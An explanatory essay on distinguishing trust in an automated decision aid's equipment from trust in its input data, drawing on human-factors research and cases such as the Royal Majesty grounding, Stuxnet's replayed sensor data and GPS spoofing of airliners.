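# Trusting a machine while distrusting its information: global and piecemeal trust in automated decision aids

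## What does it mean to trust a machine but not its information?

An automated decision aid takes in data and gives a person an estimate, a warning or a recommendation, but the person makes the decision. Examples include a ship's navigation display and the software a military staff uses to track enemy aircraft. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, have asked since at least the 1980s how much operators trust such systems and whether they trust them too much or too little. A person can trust the equipment while doubting the data that feed it, but much of this research treats the aid as a single thing that a person trusts more or less.

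Suppose a ship's officer is steering through fog by a satellite navigation display. The receiver times the signal from each satellite, multiplies the travel time by the speed of light (about 300 metres per microsecond) to get a distance, and combines several distances into a position. Now somebody nearby transmits counterfeit signals, slightly stronger than the real ones and timed to match what a receiver two kilometres further east would pick up. The receiver locks on to them and does its usual arithmetic, and the display shows the ship two kilometres east of its true position. Engineers call this spoofing. A technician would find no fault in the receiver, and a second receiver of the same model, mounted next to it, would show the same false position.

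Should the officer trust the display? Put that way, the question has no good answer. The equipment deserves trust and the position does not.

### From data to output

Input data reach an automated decision aid from sensors, databases, networks or people. The aid's equipment receives and stores the data, its processing turns them into a result, and the person sees the output. Here, "the machine" means the equipment and the processing together, not the data.

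If *x* stands for the input data and *f* for the processing, the output is *f(x)*. A sound machine guarantees that the person gets *f(x)*, correctly computed. It guarantees nothing about whether *x* describes the world. (The separation is a little less clean than the notation suggests, because good processing often includes checks on its own input. A navigation program might reject any position that would require the ship to have moved at 200 knots. A careful forger shifts the position slowly.)

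In larger systems, information passes through more steps before it reaches the user. Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998), in *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, use the example of a data fusion processor, which estimates the military situation and the threat from many sensors and other sources. The processor converts incoming reports to a common frame, works out which ones concern the same object, and estimates where that object is and what it is, partly by consulting stored databases. It then assesses the situation as a whole. A threat on a commander's screen may therefore result from a false entry several steps earlier, even if every later step ran perfectly. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, gives the example of an enemy who alters the number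 and type of aircraft that a command system lists for an airbase, so that software displaying the list faithfully would show false information.

The boundary between a machine and its data depends on the aid in question. A broken radar is faulty equipment, but for a fusion processor that uses its output, it is a source of bad input data. Data corruption covers any change, accidental or deliberate, that makes input data misrepresent the world, so it includes both outdated charts and forged signals.

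### Trust, reliance and the fit between trust and capability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about trust in both people and machines, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a piece of automation. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter. An officer who can see the coast in clear weather depends little on the display, so the question of whether she trusts it hardly comes up.

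The definition treats trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers define it as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the resulting state of vulnerability. Lee and See distinguish these definitions using Ajzen and Fishbein's framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance, which means acting on the aid's output, is a behaviour. Workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on can also affect whether someone who trusts an aid relies on it.

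So people's trust in information does not always match how they act on it. An officer may doubt the position on the display and steer by it anyway, because the channel is narrow and she has no time to take a bearing. Another may trust the position fully and still take a bearing because company rules require one. Daly describes an experiment by Fields (2001) in which something like the first case occurred. Participants in a simulated command post could contact a source to verify suspect information, but reported that they had been too busy to do so or had forgotten that they could. Their behaviour alone would have suggested a confidence in the information that they may not have had.

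Lee and See separate several properties that describe how well a person's trust fits what the aid can do. In everyday talk of "too much" or "too little" trust, people treat these properties as one.

Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. If a navigation aid gives a position within 100 metres of the truth 95 times in 100, an officer who expects roughly that accuracy is well calibrated. If she expects it never to fail, she overtrusts it and will probably misuse it, which means relying on it when it does not merit reliance. If she expects it to fail half the time, she distrusts it and will probably leave a useful tool switched off, which researchers call disuse.

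Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose an officer works with several navigation aids, some right 60 per cent of the time and others 99 per cent, but her trust in them always stays between 78 and 82 per cent. Her trust is about right on average, but it barely helps her tell a good aid from a bad one.

Functional specificity is the degree to which trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes instead of the system as a whole. An officer whose trust is functionally specific might accept the ship's position shown on the display but disregard the estimated time of arrival, because she knows the estimate ignores the tide. If her trust had low functional specificity, she would trust everything on the display to the same degree.

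Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment and between situations. The same officer might lower her trust when she enters waters where other ships have reported odd satellite positions, and raise it again when she leaves. With low temporal specificity, her trust would follow only the long-run record, so after years of good service it would stay high even in those waters.

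### Global and piecemeal trust

Global trust is a single judgement about a decision aid as a whole. Piecemeal trust is a set of separate judgements about its parts, such as its equipment, processing and input data.

Global trust does not distinguish between faults in a machine and errors in its data. Suppose that a machine works correctly 99 per cent of the time and its data are true 80 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent and errors never cancel out, the output is right about 79 per cent of the time (0.99 × 0.80). A second aid, whose machine works correctly 80 per cent of the time and whose data are true 99 per cent of the time, is right equally often. A person with global trust can be perfectly calibrated to both aids but will see no difference between them. A person with piecemeal trust would look for a better data source for the first aid and call a technician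 for the second.

Global trust is enough when an operator can only accept or reject the output, because she then needs only the product of the two figures. She needs to know each figure separately when she can do something about one of them, or when only one of them changes.

The way trust forms also gives us reason to expect people to mix the parts up. Lee and See name three kinds of information that support trust in automation: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer the quality of the process from the performance they see, or expect good performance because they know the process is good. Both inferences go wrong when the data are false. The officer who knows how well built her receiver is concludes that the position it reports must be right. If she later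 discovers that the position was two kilometres out, she concludes that the receiver is poor, and perhaps replaces it. None of the three kinds of information concerns the data directly. One could include the data under process, since an algorithm that does not check its input does not suit a place where forgery is common, but that is a stretch.

It is unclear who first used the terms "global" and "piecemeal" in this sense. The closest established term is functional specificity. Global trust is low functional specificity, and piecemeal trust is high functional specificity applied to the links of the chain. The fit is imperfect because Lee and See have in mind functions, sub-functions and modes, which all belong to the automation, whereas input data come from outside it and may have a separate, possibly hostile, author. Their review also uses "global trust" differently, to mean trust in people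 in general as opposed to trust in a specific person. Dillon and Morris (1996) drew a plainer version of the distinction before the review. As Daly reports, they suggested that the value of an information system to a decision-maker depends partly on trust in the system and partly on trust in the source of the information.

System-wide and component-specific trust sound similar to global and piecemeal trust but concern a different problem. Modern products often bundle several automated aids, and Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, ask whether users distinguish between the aids or treat them as one system. For example, a driver whose adaptive cruise control (which keeps a car's distance from the car ahead) fails might also lose trust in the car's other automated functions. Users with system-wide trust treat all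 the aids as equally reliable, while users with component-specific trust judge each aid by its own reliability.

Those aids work independently, whereas the parts that piecemeal trust distinguishes work in sequence inside a single aid, so a fault in the data affects every later part. This changes what a sensible person should conclude from a failure. When one of several independent aids fails, the others are as good as before, and system-wide distrust is an error. But if a ship's chart display, autopilot and distress beacon all take their position from the same receiver, a counterfeit signal should lead the officer to doubt the position in all three, while trusting the devices themselves as much as before. An officer who thinks only in terms of components has no easy way to express this distinction.

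### Where the question came from

Most early laboratory work on trust in automation did not need to distinguish trust in a machine from trust in its information. In the best-known experiments, by Muir and Moray and by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated industrial process with automatic controls that sometimes went wrong, but nobody was lying to the operator. Daly points out that staff in a military command post, by contrast, have to cope with deliberate deception by an enemy as well as mechanical failure. He says there was no research on that situation until shortly before he wrote.

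Most of what little research there was came from the State University of New York at Buffalo, where a group of industrial engineers worked for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the late 1990s under the heading "Crew Systems for Information Warfare". Llinas and colleagues define information warfare as actions to deny, exploit, corrupt, destroy or safeguard information. The group studied what it called aided adversarial decision-making, in which people decide with the help of computers while an opponent may be tampering with what the computers receive. In the first phase, from April 1996 to February 1997, the group analysed where such decisions are vulnerable. It assumed that commanders would have ever better aids but would still depend on the accuracy of the information and on their own ability to interpret the aids' output. At the end of the phase, the group recommended, among other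 things, research on patterns of human trust in automation.

The second phase took this up by examining when personnel should trust an aid and when they should look for other information. That is a more useful question than how much people trust the aid, because looking elsewhere makes sense when the data are suspect, even if nothing is wrong with the machine. Daly reports that this phase produced a framework for experiments and a trust questionnaire, and that a third phase began experiments that varied the apparent cause of a failure, including sabotage. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the questionnaire was developed.

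The framework rested on the lens model, a standard tool in the psychology of judgement. A person cannot observe directly whether an aid is trustworthy, so she judges from cues such as how predictable its behaviour has been. The researcher models how the cues relate to the aid's actual trustworthiness and how the person uses them, and can then compare the two to measure calibration. Yet Daly's diagram of the model shows only one trustworthiness and one level of trust, so it is a model of global trust, even though it has its origins in deception. A piecemeal version would need a separate lens for each part, since the cues differ. A ship's officer can judge the receiver from a self-test and a maintenance record, and the data from a radar bearing or a depth sounding that disagrees with the chart.

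Daly's own experiment has the same limitation. He put 40 participants, most of them cadets or Air Force officers studying at the institute, in front of a simulated air battle and gave them recommendations they could accept or ignore. His design represents information warfare as a drop in "automation reliability" from 100 to 85 per cent, and his hypotheses concern only trust in the system's automation. A participant who thought the software was excellent but its information was poisoned could not record the two opinions separately.

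## Why does the separation matter when data may be corrupted?

It matters whether people judge a machine separately from its information because false data can reach a decision aid by many routes without leaving any sign in the equipment. A person who knows where to expect false data can make better decisions than one who knows only how good the aid is on average. In the first phase of the Buffalo project, Llinas and colleagues traced these routes by asking what information a data fusion processor needs at each step and where an opponent could interfere with it.

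### Where a data fusion aid depends on outside information

The processor needs each sensor's position, clock offset and systematic error, or bias, to convert reports from different sensors to a common frame. Small errors in these values have large effects. If an aircraft flies at 300 metres per second and one radar's clock is two seconds out, that radar will place the aircraft 600 metres from where the other sensors do, and the screen may show two aircraft instead of one.

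The processor decides which reports belong together by generating hypotheses that could explain them, scoring each for likelihood and selecting the best assignment. Llinas and colleagues conclude that the generating step depends most on knowledge of the outside world, such as how densely aircraft fly in the area and how they manoeuvre. If the processor doesn't generate the true hypothesis, it cannot select it, however carefully it scores the others.

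The processor then usually tracks each aircraft with a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position, compares the prediction with the new report and corrects its estimate by part of the difference. This works well against random error but cannot remove a systematic bias, which the Phase 1 report names as a major vulnerability. A simple average has the same limitation. Suppose each radar reading is off by about 100 metres at random, and somebody has also shifted every reading 500 metres north. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random error to about 10 metres (100 divided by the square root of 100), but the 500-metre shift remains, however many readings are averaged.

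The processor judges whether the situation as a whole is a threat by estimating whether the other side has a lethal capability, an opportunity to use it and the intent to do so. Sensors can't measure intent, so the processor infers it by matching the current picture against stored knowledge of enemy doctrine, forces, terrain and air routes. Because much of this knowledge comes from peacetime intelligence, an opponent can corrupt it long before a war by behaving misleadingly in exercises. Such systems also rely heavily on the past and tend to treat unexpected events as anomalies instead of clues.

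An opponent who exploits these weaknesses wants the processor to keep working so that it will produce the false conclusion. As Llinas and colleagues put it, the system "should be deceived, not jammed". They assume that nobody can protect all the information in a network at an acceptable cost, so some of it will always be corrupt. Their concern is whether the corruption has reached the items on which a decision depends.

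### What the user can notice

A 1996 draft US Air Force doctrine document, which Llinas and colleagues draw on, lists three ways to interfere with an opponent's information. Denial withholds information, leaving gaps in what the opponent knows. Disruption breaks the lines that carry information, so the opponent understands what is happening too late to act. Distortion inserts false information, ideally leading the opponent to act as the attacker wishes.

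A user has some chance of noticing denial or disruption. If jamming blinds a radar, part of the screen may go blank, and if a link fails, reports stop arriving. But a program that keeps showing every aircraft at its last known position, without the time of the last report, shows a false picture when a link fails. People also tend to overlook sources whose silence is informative, one of the biases the Phase 1 report lists. Distortion can be even harder to notice because the screen may still look full and up to date.

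The doctrine document uses the term "information attack" for manipulating or destroying information "without visibly changing the physical entity within which it resides". For example, an attacker might insert false entries into a radar's data stream so that anti-aircraft missiles miss their targets. Inspecting the radar set would not reveal the tampering. Pollard, Segal and Devost (2018) draw a similar contrast for civilian networks in *Trust War*, a commentary on cyber conflict. When an attack takes a website down, people can see that something is wrong, but altered data are much harder to detect.

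Sensors miss some of what happens, processing discards some of what they collect, and the display shows only part of the result. Fusing readings from several sensors can further hide evidence that the data is corrupted. If two radars disagreed by a kilometre, anyone who saw both readings would worry, but a commander who saw only the fused position would not know they disagreed.

A measure of information that Llinas and colleagues take from Yovits and his co-workers makes the difference between denial and distortion more exact. If a person can choose among *m* courses of action, and *P*₁ to *Pₘ* are the probabilities that she chooses each of them, the amount of information in her decision state is

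*I* = *m*(*P*₁² + *P*₂² + … + *Pₘ*²) − 1.

Suppose a commander can defend either the north or the south. If she has no idea which to choose, both probabilities are 0.5 and *I* is 0. If a true report makes her favour the north by 0.9 to 0.1, *I* rises to 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) − 1 = 0.64. If a forged report makes her favour the south just as strongly, *I* is also 0.64. Denial keeps *I* near zero, and she can tell that she is guessing, but distortion can make her as confident as a true report would.

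### How people respond to false information

Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, review research on information that can harm people's thinking and behaviour. They distinguish misinformation (false, whatever the intent), disinformation (false and spread deliberately) and malinformation (true, but used to do harm). Misinformation or disinformation that enters a decision aid corrupts its data. True information can also mislead, and doubting the data gives little protection against it. Before the Normandy landings, for instance, the Allies dropped two bombs in the Pas de Calais for every one in Normandy. A German officer who checked the bombing reports would have found them accurate, but they could still have misled him about where the Allies would land.

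Most of the review's findings on false information favour the attacker. People tend to believe what they hear, whatever their mental workload, and often ignore contextual clues about whether a message is true. False information can keep influencing their judgements after a correction, and it influences them more when it comes from a source they find credible, as a decision aid with a good record presumably is. Warnings and extra time to deliberate help, but operators often lack the time, and experienced people rely more on recognising familiar patterns when under pressure.

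These findings come mostly from tests in which people rate statements or headlines as true or false, with little at stake. Allred and colleagues criticise this narrowness and point out that human factors researchers, who do study operators at work, have scarcely examined the effects of false information. We don't know, for example, whether an experienced operator's feel for patterns protects her against subtly altered data or makes her easier to fool. Research on attacks against AI systems has a similar gap. *Position* (2025) counts only 9 of 9,275 adversarial AI papers from 2021 to 2025 as dealing meaningfully with human topics. So we have good reason to expect operators to accept distorted data, but no reliable figure for how often they do.

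### What selective reliance is worth

Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time when its data are sound and 20 per cent of the time when they are corrupted. The person using it is right 75 per cent of the time without help. She works in two situations. Situation A makes up 90 per cent of cases, and corruption affects 2 per cent of them. Situation B makes up the remaining 10 per cent, and there corruption affects 40 per cent. (The numbers are invented, but A could be the open ocean and B a strait where somebody often forges satellite signals.)

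In A the aid is right 93.5 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20). In B it is right 65 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20), which is worse than the person alone. Her results depend on when she relies on it:

| Policy | Right in A | Right in B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the aid | 93.5% | 65% | 90.65% |
| Never rely on it | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rely on it only in A | 93.5% | 75% | 91.65% |

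Relying on the aid only in A beats constant reliance by one percentage point overall, but by ten points within B. Out of 10,000 decisions, 1,000 fall in B, and she gets 750 of those right instead of 650. The overall gain is small because B is rare.

It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but an attacker will probably choose places where mistakes do a lot of harm. If a mistake in B does ten times as much harm as one in A, relying on the aid only in A reduces the total harm from mistakes by about a quarter compared with constant reliance.

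Knowing the aid's average accuracy does not help her find this policy. The aid is right with probability 0.95 − 0.75*c*, where *c* is the share of cases with corrupted data, so she should rely on it when *c* is below about 27 per cent. Averaged over both situations, *c* is only 5.8 per cent, and the aid is right 90.65 per cent of the time. A person with perfectly calibrated global trust knows this average, sees that it beats her own 75 per cent, and relies on the aid in both situations.

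She could do better still if she could tell in each case whether the data were sound. She would then also use the aid on the sound cases in B, and would be right 87 per cent of the time in B and 93.84 per cent overall.

### When belief or distrust spreads too far

A person with global trust forms her opinion of the aid mostly in A, where she gets most of her experience, and carries it into B. An opponent can encourage this carryover. Llinas and colleagues describe a typical military tactic of letting the enemy succeed often enough that he keeps attending to the same cues after they have become false.

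She could avoid the error without piecemeal trust if her single opinion of the aid had enough temporal specificity to fall when she enters B. But the aid gives her no reason to lower it, because the display looks the same in B and the receiver still passes its self-test. Unless she has already seen the aid fail there often enough to notice a pattern, she needs information about the data, such as a warning that somebody is forging signals in the strait.

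She makes the opposite error if she finds out that the aid was badly wrong in B, decides that it is no good and stops using it everywhere. Her accuracy in A, where nine out of ten cases fall, drops from 93.5 to 75 per cent. Her overall accuracy is 16.65 points lower than if she relied on the aid only in A, whereas trusting it everywhere would have lowered it by one point. Even if mistakes in B were ten times as serious, never using the aid would still be the worst of the three policies.

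Failures seem to affect trust strongly. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants completed 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Lee and Moray found that trust took time to recover even after a passing fault. Both results concern failures of automation, but Llinas and colleagues expect corrupted data to have much the same effect as an intermittent fault, lowering operators' trust in an aid that would otherwise perform well.

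An attacker may want to destroy an enemy's confidence in his information systems. The doctrine document lists this among the possible results of an information attack, along with forcing the enemy back to less technical means. Pollard and colleagues argue that loss of trust is increasingly the main purpose of cyber-attacks, though this is their interpretation of recent events and they do not measure it.

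Llinas and colleagues use "mistrust" for any incorrect level of trust, whether a person distrusts a competent aid or trusts an incompetent one. Their definition doesn't allow for a competent aid with false data, because they count the effects of corrupted information against the aid's technical competence. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, come closer to covering this case with their definition of cognitive security. They define people as secure to the degree that they use sound information over other information in their judgements and decisions, so somebody who rejects everything is no more secure than somebody who believes everything.

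Their model also treats evidence from a discredited source as fitting every possibility equally well. In Bayesian reasoning, a person multiplies her prior belief in each possibility by how well the new evidence fits it, so this evidence leaves her beliefs unchanged. An officer who discounts the satellite position in the strait should therefore return to what she believed before she saw the display. She has no reason to conclude that the ship must be somewhere else, or that the receiver is broken.

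### If somebody altered the data, why trust the machine?

Whoever changed the data may have changed the software too. On this view, an officer who discovers a false position should extend her distrust to her equipment, and is naive if she doesn't.

The Phase 1 report partly supports this objection. It distinguishes indirect information warfare, which manages what an opponent's sensors observe, from direct information warfare, which changes information inside the opponent's systems, for example with a software virus. A direct attack could plant a false bias in the tracking process or alter the assumptions built into the Kalman filter. The processing would then be wrong as well as the input. Pollard and colleagues add that defenders find it extremely difficult to know whether an attacker has manipulated data or weakened a system's integrity.

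Whether distrust of the data should extend to the machine depends on whether the two faults could share a cause. The faults are independent when whatever corrupts the data doesn't affect the equipment. Someone with a transmitter can forge satellite signals without access to the ship. Decoy aircraft also work from outside, and a chart can go out of date without any change to the computer that displays it. In these cases, learning that the data are false should not change the officer's estimate of how likely the machine is to be faulty.

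Faults in the data and the machine share a cause when one person or event can affect both. An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to edit both a ship's chart database and the program that displays it. A supplier's bad update can contain wrong data and faulty code. Lightning can damage an antenna and the computer connected to it. Data can also become part of the machine. If an enemy behaves misleadingly in peacetime exercises and analysts turn their observations into rules in a knowledge base, the processing itself becomes wrong without the enemy tampering with any software.

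Suppose that in 1,000 missions, outsiders forge sensor signals in 90 and intruders alter data through the network in another 10. In five of those ten, the intruders also change the software. Before an operator knows anything about a particular mission, the chance that somebody has changed the software is 0.5 per cent. If she learns only that the data are false, the chance rises to 5 per cent (5 missions out of 100). So the objection is right that false data should make her more suspicious of the machine, but the machine is still probably sound. The estimate changes again if she learns how the false data got in. If they came through the network, the chance is 50 per cent. If they came from a forged signal, the chance is zero in this example, and in practice no higher than the ordinary risk.

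Distrust should therefore extend to everything the cause of the false data could have affected. An intruder in the chart database casts doubt on other programs on the same network, but not on a magnetic compass. When nobody knows how the data became false and the stakes are high, it makes sense to suspect everything that could have been affected until somebody has examined it. Pollard and colleagues imagine false records in a financial clearing house, which stands between the two sides of a trade. Its operators would have to take the system offline while analysts worked out which records were real, and it would be reasonable to distrust all of it until then.

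A machine that seems to be working normally should not reassure operators much, since a deceiver needs it to keep producing believable output. Even if both the machine and the data are compromised, operators still need to judge them separately because the repairs are different. Reinstalling clean software can remove a malicious program, but false records stay in the database until operators restore it too.

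## What has happened when working equipment carried false data?

In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* steered by a false position for about 33 hours because a cable had come loose. The case resembles the invented example of the ship's officer who steers by a forged position, except that nobody had forged the data.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage from logs, equipment tests and testimony. The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and thought it was in "perfect" condition. Soon after leaving harbour, he compared the ship's two position receivers, one using GPS satellites and the other Loran-C, a system of land-based radio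 stations. Their positions agreed to within about a nautical mile.

Less than an hour into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, began to separate from its connector. The signal dropped out, came back briefly, and was lost for good at about 13:11. As designed, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship off course.

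The wind blew from the east-northeast at about 16 knots. The NTSB estimated that this could create a current of 0.32 knots, enough to carry the ship about 8 miles in a day. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides. The *Royal Majesty* ran aground 17 miles west of her intended track, so she had drifted at about half a knot on average.

The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second, showing "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen, marking the positions it sent out as invalid, and closing a switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the installer had not connected an alarm, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch probably couldn't hear the chirp. The autopilot, made by a different company, did not check whether positions were marked invalid. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send blanks or stop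 sending, while the receiver's designers assumed that any device using its data would read the mark. So the console went on showing the ship on its track.

The broken connection was an equipment fault in the receiver. The autopilot and the map display were in full working order, but the receiver gave them false data.

The autopilot checked the receiver by keeping a separate dead-reckoning position, and it sounded a loud alarm if the two positions differed by more than 200 metres. This worked well while the receiver was using satellites. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log. Those instruments missed the ship's drift, so the two positions agreed with each other while both grew further from the ship's true position. The error reached 17 miles without triggering the alarm.

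The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart would agree with the screen even if the position was wrong.

On the last evening the chief officer was watching for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 a target appeared on his radar roughly when and where he expected the buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the target by eye, but he took it for the entrance buoy and told the master that the ship had passed it. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

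The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes. He did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". The lookouts then reported blue and white water straight ahead. The ship grounded at 22:25 on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

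The officers could have checked the GPS position against plenty of independent evidence. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position at the grounding site. Visibility was at least 10 miles. If the second officer had set his radar to a range of 12 miles instead of 6, he would have seen Nantucket. The depth sounder's alarm could have warned him perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at the harbour setting of zero metres. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since at a steady drift the ship would have been some 14 miles off by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two positions.

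The officers doubted neither the GPS receiver nor its data. When something didn't fit, the second officer doubted the radar instead.

The officers knew that GPS data could go bad while the equipment was sound. In earlier months, obstructions and interference had sometimes made the map on the screen jump about, which the crew called "chopping". It usually set off the position alarm and lasted a few minutes. Their routine was to switch the autopilot to a mode that simply held a course and then silence the alarm. This was piecemeal trust of a sort, but they had learned to recognise bad data by a jumping map and a loud alarm, and dead reckoning produced neither. The NTSB borrowed the term "primary/backup inversion" for their habit of relying on the alarm, which was only a backup, instead of reading the receiver's own status display.

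Other explanations overlap with this one. The system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have decided that they didn't need a second source of position. The map was also vivid and detailed, and the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". They had trained for only a few weeks on the job, mostly in normal conditions, so they had little practice with malfunctions. The investigators could not observe what the officers believed at the time, and the people who testified had reason to protect themselves. Still, the second officer's remark about the radar supports the NTSB's reading, because in it he used the GPS to explain away a missing buoy.

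### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes, and the plant connects them in groups called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers read the sensors and operate the valves and motors. Control room staff see the data that the controllers pass on.

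The security analyst Ralph Langner and his colleagues spent three years studying Stuxnet. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) called the resulting report, Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the definitive analysis. The report covers two attack routines. The better-known one changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. An earlier one was far more complex and stealthy, and it attacked the system that protects the cascades, according to the Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013).

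The stealthier routine put its own code between the controller's legitimate program and the equipment, so incoming sensor readings and outgoing commands both passed through it. At first it passed everything along, and the plant ran as usual while the code monitored the process for a particular combination of conditions. When these occurred, it recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, then played the recording back in a loop for as long as the sabotage lasted.

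The legitimate program kept running and received the recorded values as if they were current. The control room screens and any alarms that relied on software received the same values. An operator would have seen a plant in normal operation, because the readings had been recorded earlier, when that plant was operating normally.

In the notation used earlier, the program correctly computed *f(x)*, but *x* described the plant as it had been before the sabotage began. The sensors, the legitimate program and the screens all worked, but the controller as a whole was not sound because it also contained the attack code. Llinas and colleagues call this direct information warfare. An operator who had said "the equipment is fine, the data are false" would have been only half right, and fixing the sensors would not have stopped the sabotage.

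Checking one screen against another would not have helped, because every reading that came through the compromised controller came from the same recorded loop. A gauge wired directly to the pipework would have given independent evidence. Real sensor readings fluctuate slightly and never repeat exactly, but these repeated every 21 seconds, so someone looking for repetition could in principle have detected the recording.

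The staff could also count broken centrifuges, which no software could hide, but centrifuges at Natanz broke even without sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that, according to officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, failure rates could reach ten per cent a year. In a plant with 5,000 centrifuges, that would be about 500 a year, or nearly ten a week, so a few more might not have attracted attention.

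It isn't clear what the operators believed. If they trusted the readings, the obvious conclusion was that their centrifuges were bad, perhaps because of poor parts or careless assembly. The false data would then have led them to distrust sound equipment, like the officer in the earlier example who replaces a working receiver. This is a guess based on what reasonable people would have thought, since the operators aren't known to have said so.

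The physical damage is uncertain too. The Institute for Science and International Security found that a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades in one section of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. Other cascades may have had unusual breakages, but the operators could replace centrifuges quickly and keep feeding uranium, which makes the losses hard to estimate from outside. Analysing the code can show what the attackers meant to do, but not how many centrifuges broke or which routine broke them.

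The Langner Group claims that nobody would ever have discovered the earlier routine if the attackers hadn't later released the cruder one. The claim can't be tested, but it fits the order of events Schneier describes, in which the simpler routine came years later and people found it fairly quickly.

### False satellite signals in civil aviation

Airline crews have encountered false data far more often than ships' officers or centrifuge operators. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, dates the marked increase in disruption to August 2023. A report carried by To Vima (2024) explains that militaries send out fake signals to ward off drones and missiles, and passing aircraft pick them up even though they are not the targets.

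The available counts measure different things. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), relaying an article in Aviation Week, cites a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, recorded 193 per cent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Jamming, which blocks the signal instead of faking it, rose by 67 per cent. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) cites another IATA figure, an estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, but an aircraft can lose GPS without receiving false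 data.

Reporting rules affect these numbers. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* reports 1,951 cases of interference in India between November 2023 and November 2025, a count that starts when the country's regulator made reporting compulsory. EASA (2026) asks airlines to report all spoofing but lets them leave out jamming that did not affect safety. The growth in spoofing is too large and too widespread for reporting rules alone to explain, but the exact percentages are less certain.

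### How a false position becomes a terrain warning

An airliner carries a system that warns the crew if they are about to fly into the ground. Its older, basic part uses a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground below. The newer part compares the aircraft's GPS position and altitude with a stored terrain map and sounds a "pull up" warning if the flight path ahead seems to lead into a mountain.

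Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet, but forged signals indicate that it is at 3,000 feet among hills. The receiver accepts the signals and passes on the false position, the look-ahead function calculates that there is high ground ahead, and the pilots hear a loud command to climb. The receiver, the terrain map and the warning logic have all worked correctly.

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, lists false "pull up" warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Such a climb is dangerous if another aircraft is above them, especially since a false terrain warning can take priority over a real warning about nearby traffic.

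The bulletin also notes that no specific cockpit alert shows whether a crew is experiencing jamming or spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems lose their signal, but spoofing can take longer to recognise. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024), based on the experience of flight crews and advice from manufacturers and other experts, lists the usual signs of spoofing. The aircraft's clock may jump, the wind reading may stop making sense, or the GPS position may drift from the one calculated by the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements.

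Sometimes the falsehood is obvious. In March 2024, Dan Carey, an American Airlines captain, heard a "pull up" warning over Pakistan while flying at 32,000 feet, well above any terrain. To Vima's account begins by saying that he "knew his cockpit equipment was lying to him". This wrongly blames the equipment, which was accurately reporting the false data it had received.

### What crews should do about the warnings

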